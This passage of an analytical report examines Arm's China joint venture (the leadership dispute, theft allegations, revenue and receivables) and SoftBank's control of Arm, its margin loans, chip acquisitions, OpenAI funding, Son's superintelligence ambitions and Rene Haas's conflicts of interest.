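Wu called the registration unlawful and refused to recognise it. His supporters still controlled Arm China's social-media account for a time and used it to publish these objections. Wu had also taken the seals and licences, according to Caixin's *Arm's China Venture Hires New CEO* (2025), but the seals were of little use once the register carried a new name.

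Chen was the head of China at SoftBank Investment Advisers, which manages SoftBank's Vision Fund. Liu had run Chinese technology funds and research institutes. The statement Arm published about their appointment promised that Arm China would serve its customers "fairly, equally, and without discrimination", which looks like a response to the alleged discounts. The statement also promised that Arm China would keep developing its own designs, which mattered to Chinese officials and the engineers who had worked under Wu.

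### Did Arm China take Arm's technology?

In August 2021, while Wu was still in control, the American chip analyst Dylan Patel published an article headlined "The Semiconductor Heist of the Century". The article followed an event where Arm China presented itself as an independent company and showed its own products under a new brand, XPU. Patel argued that the joint venture had broken away and taken Arm's technology with it, and that Arm had stopped supplying it with new core designs. Many news sites repeated the story.

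Arm rejected it. The company said it was still working with Arm China and that the joint venture had been free from the start to develop products for the Chinese market. Arm's 2025 description of the contract partly supports this. Under the terms it described, Arm China may not develop microprocessor cores and needs Arm's consent for any product derived from Arm's designs, but it may develop other products independently, even if they compete with Arm's.

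Most of what Arm China showed falls within these limits. Its best-known line is Zhouyi, a family of neural processing units (NPUs), which are small accelerators that run AI models inside cameras, cars, phones and PCs. It also designs Linglong processors for images and video and Shanhai security modules. Zhouyi takes some business from Arm's own NPUs, sold as Ethos, but the contract permits that. Star-MC1, a small core for simple devices, is a harder case because it runs Arm's instruction set. As Arm describes the terms, Arm China could offer such a core only with Arm's agreement. Arm did not publicly accuse it of acting without that agreement.

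The supply of new designs also continued. The P1, a PC processor that the Shanghai start-up CIX introduced in 2024, combines twelve Arm v9 cores with Arm China's Zhouyi NPU on one chip. Arm and Arm China both earn money from a product like this, and the customer gets a CPU and an AI accelerator that work together. Arm China has since put more effort into AI, and in November 2025 it launched the Zhouyi X3, designed to run language models on devices instead of in data centres.

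So the accusation of theft is weak, and no court is known to have upheld it. But the article was right that in 2021 Arm could not decide who ran the company that held its designs and its customers' data in China, and had few ways to check what happened to either. Part of that problem remains, because Arm China has its own computer systems and Arm relies on contractual duties and ordinary audit rights to protect the material it hands over.

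### The transfer to Acetone

On 28 March 2022, a month before the change in the register, Arm transferred its 48.2% stake in Arm China to Acetone Limited, a SoftBank subsidiary. Arm kept a 10% non-voting stake in Acetone, which gives it an indirect interest of about 4.8% in Arm China.

Nvidia had abandoned its purchase of Arm in February, and SoftBank wanted to list Arm on the stock market instead. A company that owns almost half of another must normally include its share of the other's profit or loss in its own accounts, which requires reliable figures. If the stake is large enough, American rules can also require audited accounts of the other company. Arm had had trouble getting timely and accurate information from Arm China, so the joint venture could have delayed the listing. After the transfer, Arm only had to estimate the value of a small investment in Acetone. It treated Arm China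 as a customer, whose payments it could check much like any other licensee's.

The transfer solved an accounting problem for Arm but left it with less formal power. Arm no longer has its own right to a seat on Arm China's board. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, sits on the board because SoftBank's subsidiary appointed him. SoftBank has the largest single stake in Arm China but cannot run the company, because its subsidiary can appoint only a minority of the directors, and those directors cannot on their own pass decisions that require a unanimous or supermajority vote.

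Arm valued its small remaining investment, a share of Acetone, at $51.5 million at the end of June 2026, $5 million less than three months earlier. At that valuation, all of Acetone would be worth $515 million and all of Arm China about $1.07 billion, well below the $1.5 billion implied by the 2018 sale. The comparison is rough because non-voting shares are worth less and Acetone may have other assets or debts.

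### What Arm earns through Arm China

Arm China matters to Arm mainly as a customer. It provided $791 million of Arm's revenue in fiscal 2026, or about 16%. This is Arm's revenue from the joint venture, not the joint venture's total sales.

| Period | Arm's revenue from Arm China ($m) | Share of Arm's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 670 | 17% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 791 | 16% |
| April – June 2025 | 201 | 19% |
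| April – June 2026 | 189 | 15% |

Annual revenue from Arm China rose by 18% in fiscal 2026, while Arm's total revenue grew by 23%. In the following quarter, revenue from Arm China fell by 6% compared with a year earlier. Arm's quarterly accounts combine royalties from Arm China with those from other companies in which Arm or SoftBank has an interest, but the others contributed very little. Arm China's royalties therefore appear to have risen slightly, from about $115 million to around $120 million, while licence fees appear to have fallen from about $86 million to $71 million or less. China's overall share of Arm's revenue fell from 25% in fiscal 2023 to 19% in fiscal 2025, which is clearer evidence of a decline than a single quarter of licence income.

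At the end of March 2026 Arm China owed Arm $296 million, or $276 million after deducting the $20 million that Arm owed it. By the end of June the net debt had grown to $283.5 million. The $296 million equals about four and a half months of Arm's revenue from the joint venture. Arm's other customers, excluding SoftBank, owed closer to three and a half months' worth.

Arm has set aside $28 million in case Arm China does not pay in full, up from $16 million a year earlier. That is about nine-tenths of the $31 million it has set aside for bad debts from all customers. For Chinese customers, Arm normally sets aside nothing for debts up to 90 days old, 2.44% for those between 91 days and a year old, and the full amount for older debts. At these rates, a provision of $28 million means that more than $20 million of Arm China's debt was probably over a year old.

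These sums would not endanger a company with $3.6 billion in cash and deposits. Arm has also said that earlier late payments, which it had to spend resources to collect, did no material harm. Losing the joint venture would be far more serious, because Arm expects substantially all of its Chinese revenue to keep coming through it and says that revenue would be difficult to replace. Arm also warns that licensing designs to Chinese customers outside the agreement could damage relations with Arm China. If a third party claims that Arm's designs infringe its patents, Arm must cover the resulting losses of Arm China and its customers. China's controls on moving money abroad can also delay payments even when Arm China is willing to make them.

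### Who runs it now

Liu and Eric Chen stepped down in February 2025, and Chen Feng became sole chief executive. Caixin's *Chen Feng* (2025) describes him as an engineer who began at Bell Labs in the United States, returned to China in 2002 to direct design services at the foundry SMIC, and later became a senior vice-president of Rockchip, a Chinese chip designer. He came from the local chip industry, whereas Eric Chen had come from SoftBank. HOPU's founder, Fang Fenglei, was chairman at the time, according to an unnamed source cited by Taipei Times (2025).

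Since April 2022, Wu and companies he effectively controls have brought several cases in China against decisions of Arm China's board and aspects of its governance. By May 2025, Arm China had won every case decided at trial, though some were open to appeal. Arm still listed the cases as a risk because a defeat could force new changes in management and reduce SoftBank's ability to oversee Arm China. A repeat of 2020 is less likely under China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, although someone who refuses to hand over the seal can still cause a great deal of trouble. The law confirms that the new legal representative signs the application to change the register, and provides that a legal representative who resigns as director or manager automatically gives up that role too.

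Arm and Arm China depend on each other. Without new designs from Arm, the joint venture would have little to sell apart from its own NPUs and other supporting products. If they split, Arm would have to rebuild its sales and support in China and persuade customers to sign new contracts while competitors offered them RISC-V. Neither has much to gain from a break, which probably protects Arm better than its 4.8% interest does.

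The AGI CPU may slightly reduce Arm's dependence on Arm China, whose exclusive rights concern the sublicensing of designs. If those rights do not extend to finished chips, Arm can sell directly to ByteDance and Lenovo and keep the whole price. Arm already has a wholly owned marketing company in Shanghai, Arm Chuangxin. In spring 2026, Arm also ended an agreement under which Arm China supplied it with outsourced services, at a cost of $6.8 million. However, direct chip sales could create a new conflict with Arm China, whose customers include Chinese companies that design their own server processors.

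## SoftBank's control of Arm and its plans for AI

SoftBank owns roughly 86% of Arm, and its subsidiary Acetone holds the largest stake in Arm China. Masayoshi Son founded the group in 1981, runs it from Tokyo and chairs Arm's board. SoftBank borrows against its Arm shares, pays Arm for chip design, and has bought two other chip companies to work alongside Arm. It has put tens of billions of dollars, much of it borrowed, into OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

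### The 2016 purchase and the failed sale to Nvidia

SoftBank bought Arm in September 2016 for £24.3 billion, or about $32 billion, which was 43% above its stock-market value. It promised the British government that Arm would keep its head office in Cambridge and at least double its British staff within five years. SoftBank later moved a quarter of the shares into its Vision Fund, which also invests money from outside backers such as Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

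In September 2020, after heavy losses on other investments, SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for up to $40 billion. Nvidia was to pay $21.5 billion in its own shares and $12 billion in cash, plus $1.5 billion in shares for Arm's staff and $5 billion if Arm met financial targets.

Regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States objected to Nvidia buying Arm because Nvidia competes with Arm's licensees. As Arm's owner, Nvidia could have charged those rivals more, given them new cores late, or steered Arm's engineers towards features that suited its own products. It would also have seen the confidential plans that licensees share with Arm. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, citing harm to competition in driver-assistance chips, data-centre networking chips and Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies. Nvidia offered to maintain open licensing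 and keep licensees' secrets from its own staff. The British regulator doubted such promises would work, because a supplier can slow its support without openly refusing anything.

Nvidia and Arm replied that Arm was too small to challenge x86 in data centres on its own, and that stock-market investors would press it to pursue short-term profit instead of research. Events have not supported this, since the largest cloud companies adopted Arm CPUs anyway and Arm spent $838 million, or 65% of its revenue, on research and development between April and June 2026.

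SoftBank and Nvidia abandoned the sale of Arm on 8 February 2022. SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit, Nvidia kept a 20-year Arm licence, and Rene Haas became Arm's chief executive the same day. In August 2023 SoftBank bought back the Vision Fund's quarter of Arm for $16.1 billion, which valued the company at $64 billion. On 14 September it listed Arm on Nasdaq at $51 a share, valuing the company at $54.5 billion. It sold about a tenth of the company for roughly $5 billion.

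### What the majority decides

SoftBank kept about 923 million Arm shares after the listing. If it still held all of them at the end of June 2026, it owned 86.4% of Arm's 1,068 million shares. The percentage has fallen from 90% because Arm pays its staff partly in new shares.

Under British company law, electing or removing directors takes a simple majority of votes. Changing the company's constitution takes 75%, as does issuing shares for cash without first offering them to existing shareholders. SoftBank has enough votes to approve any of these alone, and nobody can buy Arm without SoftBank's agreement.

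Other shareholders rely mainly on the law for protection. Arm's directors, including those SoftBank nominates, owe their duties to Arm and must declare personal interests in its contracts. Arm must also publish its dealings with SoftBank. Nasdaq requires an audit committee of independent directors, but it does not require a company with a controlling shareholder to have a mostly independent board. British courts can help shareholders treated unfairly by a majority, but most outside investors hold American depositary shares, which a bank issues. The bank is the registered shareholder, so these investors may have to exchange their depositary shares for ordinary shares before they can sue.

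### Borrowing against Arm shares

SoftBank can raise money against its Arm shares without giving up votes by taking out a margin loan. It pledges shares to a group of banks, which lend it part of the shares' value. If the share price falls so far that the loan exceeds an agreed percentage of that value, the banks make a margin call, and SoftBank must repay some of the loan or pledge more shares. If it does neither, the banks can sell the pledged shares.

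金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026) puts SoftBank's financing against Arm shares at $20 billion, while Insider Monkey's *SoftBank Is Raising $11 Billion for OpenAI*, published a month later, puts it at $25 billion. Both figures are probably borrowing limits, and SoftBank could owe much less. In December 2025 Reuters reported that $11.5 billion of the facility was still unused, which left about $8.5 billion borrowed.

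The terms that would trigger a margin call are not public. The table shows a hypothetical case in which SoftBank borrows $20 billion against $60 billion of shares and the banks make a margin call once the loan exceeds 50% of the shares' value.

| Fall in Arm's share price | Value of pledged shares ($bn) | Loan as % of that value | Cash needed to return to 50% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 33% | 0 |
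| 20% | 48 | 42% | 0 |
| 33% | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 30 | 67% | 5 |
| 60% | 24 | 83% | 8 |

SoftBank would be unlikely to lose control of Arm this way. It could lose about 389 million shares before its stake fell to half. Selling that many would raise $20 billion at about $51 a share, Arm's listing price, or $25 billion at about $64. Arm's shares traded well above both prices in 2025, so the banks would need to sell fewer of them to raise the same amount.

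A forced sale could still do a lot of damage. At $100 a share, the banks would have to sell 200 million shares to recover $20 billion, and investors other than SoftBank hold only about 145 million. The market would struggle to absorb so many at once, and the falling price would reduce the value of any remaining collateral.

SoftBank leaves these loans out of its own measure of debt. Its policy is to keep its loan-to-value ratio (net debt divided by the value of its investments) below 25%, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. In its annual report, SoftBank Group (2026) says it subtracts asset-backed borrowing from both the debt and the investments. Suppose a company has $100 billion of investments, $20 billion of ordinary net debt and $20 billion of margin loans. Its ratio is 40% if all the debt is counted, but 25% (20 divided by 80) by SoftBank's method.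 The method is reasonable where lenders can claim only the pledged shares, but it makes the group look less indebted than counting all the debt would.

### SoftBank as Arm's customer

SoftBank also pays Arm for technology licences and design services. Arm earned $704 million from these in fiscal 2026, up from $145 million a year earlier. This $559 million increase made up about 61% of Arm's total revenue growth of $913 million. Arm's revenue grew by 23%, or by about 9% excluding SoftBank.

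| Period | Arm's revenue from SoftBank ($m) | A year earlier ($m) | Share of Arm's revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 704 | 145 | 61% |
| April – June 2026 | 193 | 126 | 28% |
| July – September 2026 | 209 | about 179 | about 10% |

SoftBank's share of the growth has dropped quickly, because its payments are levelling off while other customers sign more licences. AlphaSense reports that management expected the agreement to bring in around $209 million a quarter for the rest of the fiscal year. SoftBank still accounted for 27% of Arm's licence income in the latest quarter.

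Arm had not yet billed SoftBank for most of this work when fiscal 2026 ended. It recorded $646 million as a contract asset, which is revenue booked for work already done that a company cannot yet invoice, usually because the contract ties payment to a later date or stage. That was half of Arm's contract assets and about three-quarters of the revenue it had booked from SoftBank over two years.

SoftBank appears to have paid its bills promptly in the next quarter, which is reassuring because a large contract asset can be a warning that a customer will not pay. Arm's *Quarterly report for the three months ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives a lower balance of $577 million even though Arm had booked another $193 million of SoftBank revenue, so Arm must have billed about $262 million in those three months. Arm China owed almost all the related-company bills that were still unpaid at the end of June.

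Little is known about the chips. Arm describes the agreement only in general terms, as technical consultancy and advice on possible partnerships, licences and other deals. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Son wanted to raise up to $100 billion for an AI chip venture called Izanagi, which would complement Arm and compete with Nvidia. That May, Nikkei reported that Arm planned an accelerator, with SoftBank helping to pay for its development and mass production starting in autumn 2025. There was no public launch by the end of that autumn. The payments under the agreement may be for a later version of this project, but neither company has confirmed this.

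Outsiders also cannot tell whether SoftBank pays Arm a fair price. If it pays too little, Arm's other shareholders subsidise SoftBank's chips. If it pays too much, they gain extra profit, but Arm's growth looks stronger than its ordinary business justifies. That could raise Arm's share price and the value of SoftBank's collateral. There is no evidence that SoftBank has set the price for this purpose, but investors can still guard against misleading growth figures by excluding SoftBank's payments.

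### Graphcore and Ampere

SoftBank bought Graphcore, an accelerator designer in Bristol, in July 2024. Press reports put the price at a little over $600 million, far below the company's 2020 valuation of $2.8 billion. Graphcore's processor has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory on the chip, which reduces the time spent fetching data from outside. The design worked, but Graphcore sold few of its chips, partly because AI developers had written their software for Nvidia's GPUs.

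In November 2025, SoftBank completed its $6.5 billion purchase of Ampere, an American designer of Arm-based server CPUs. Arm had owned a stake in Ampere before the purchase. Ampere's first main product line used Arm's Neoverse cores, while the later AmpereOne chips have up to 192 cores of Ampere's own design. Ampere's engineers have done development work for Arm since March 2026. This work cost $5 million in the first full quarter, and Arm earned $5.4 million from Ampere in the same period.

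These sums are tiny, but the arrangement gives Arm experienced chip engineers just as it starts selling the AGI CPU. It also gives SoftBank two competing server CPUs, one from Arm and one from Ampere. Arm also bought DreamBig, a designer of networking chips, for about $265 million in July 2026.

SoftBank's companies can now design the CPU, the accelerator and the network that connects them. Nvidia sells all three together. SoftBank's group still has no accelerator with a customer base or software comparable to Nvidia's, and parts bought separately may not work well together. Independent CPU designers may also wonder whether Arm will help Ampere before it helps them. Regulators had a similar concern about Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, but the problem is smaller with Ampere because it has far less of the market.

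### OpenAI and Stargate

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI was due to reach nearly $65 billion by October 2026, including $30 billion it had added in 2025. In February SoftBank expected to own about 13% of the company. That stake would be worth about $110 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, but SoftBank cannot easily sell it because OpenAI is not listed.

SoftBank has sold other holdings and borrowed heavily to pay for its stake in OpenAI. In October 2025 it sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). In 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. In September it added a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank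 Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Adding the loans together could overstate how much SoftBank owes, because it may use newer loans to repay older ones.

In August SoftBank also borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that the banks hesitated at first, and that SoftBank had to offer a guarantee from the group itself to revive the talks. The guarantee makes SoftBank liable if the shares do not cover the debt. SoftBank could also have to put up cash or repay early if OpenAI's value fell sharply. Banks can check Arm's share price daily and sell the shares on Nasdaq, but OpenAI has no market price.

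Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres, adds to SoftBank's commitments. OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025 and planned to invest $500 billion over four years. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and Arm was a technology partner. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company and was in a legal dispute with OpenAI, responded on X that the partners didn't "actually have the money". He was right that most of it still had to be raised. By September 2025 the partners had planned sites for nearly 7 gigawatts of computing and more than $400 billion of investment, including SoftBank projects in Ohio and Texas. Much of the cost falls on Oracle and other companies that build data centres and rent them to OpenAI.

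These investments support one another while AI companies prosper. OpenAI needs data centres, which contain Arm processors and sometimes Arm's own chips. Higher Arm sales should in turn raise the value of the shares against which SoftBank borrows. In a downturn, the same links would compound SoftBank's losses. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in one day in September 2026 as investors sold AI stocks (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*).

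Makiko Yoshimura, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, considers Arm's credit sound but OpenAI's very fragile, because OpenAI is a start-up exposed to fast technical change and fierce competition, 金融界 reports. SoftBank also has less cash to absorb a shock. Its cash position fell from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion (about $14 billion) between March and June 2026, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. A successful OpenAI listing would ease the pressure by giving SoftBank shares it could sell, but press reports suggest it may slip to 2027.

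### Son's aim of superintelligence

Son justifies these risks with the prospect of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as AI 10,000 times smarter than a human. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an earlier stage at which AI matches or moderately exceeds human intelligence. In October 2023 he predicted AGI within ten years. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that AI would be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and reach ASI by 2035. He said he thought he was "born to realize ASI". By February 2025 he expected AGI much sooner than he had predicted a few months earlier.

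In October 2024 Son estimated that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would require 400 gigawatts of data centres, 200 million chips and $9 trillion of investment. SoftBank's purchases make sense as preparation for demand on that scale, and its annual report includes a chapter on its plans called "Toward the ASI Era" (SoftBank Group, 2026). The forecast is hard to test because there is no accepted unit of intelligence in which one mind could score 10,000 times as high as another, and Son has not explained how he arrived at the figure. AI could also become extremely capable without SoftBank profiting, for instance if cheaper models from competitors reduced what OpenAI could charge.

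Son has said comparatively little about the dangers. In a meeting with South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in December 2025, he compared the gap between ASI and humans to that between humans and goldfish, according to Korean press reports. He argued that people need not fear ASI, because it would have no reason to eat them and could live with them as people live with pets. This is weak reassurance, since people have wiped out many species they had no wish to eat, often by taking over their habitat. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined thousands of others in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

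### Rene Haas between Arm and SoftBank

Haas joined SoftBank Group's board in 2023, and in April 2026 he took a part-time post at SoftBank Group International while remaining Arm's chief executive. Arm discloses that SoftBank's interests may conflict with those of Arm's other shareholders, and that Haas's two roles could create a conflict of interest.

In November 2026 Nvidia's board approached Haas as a possible successor to Jensen Huang, who had just stepped down as chief executive, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia approached Arm CEO Haas to succeed Huang, FT reports* (Reuters, 2026). Haas had worked at Nvidia before joining Arm in 2013. Appointing him would have revived part of the objection to the 2020 deal, because he knows the plans of many companies that compete with Nvidia. Confidentiality rules would have forbidden him to share those plans, but his knowledge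 of them would probably still have influenced his decisions about what Nvidia should build.

Eleven days after that report, Arm (2026) announced that Haas had signed a new agreement through 2033 and would become vice chairman of SoftBank Group on 1 December. Udinmwen (2026) connects the extension with Nvidia's approach, though SoftBank and Arm may already have been negotiating it.

Haas now has senior duties at both Arm and SoftBank, which gives him a conflict of interest when they negotiate over what SoftBank should pay for Arm's designs. Similar conflicts could arise if Ampere and Arm want the same customer, or if OpenAI and a company unconnected with SoftBank both want AGI CPUs that are in short supply. Arm can ask directors without ties to SoftBank to decide such cases, but SoftBank has enough votes to replace them.
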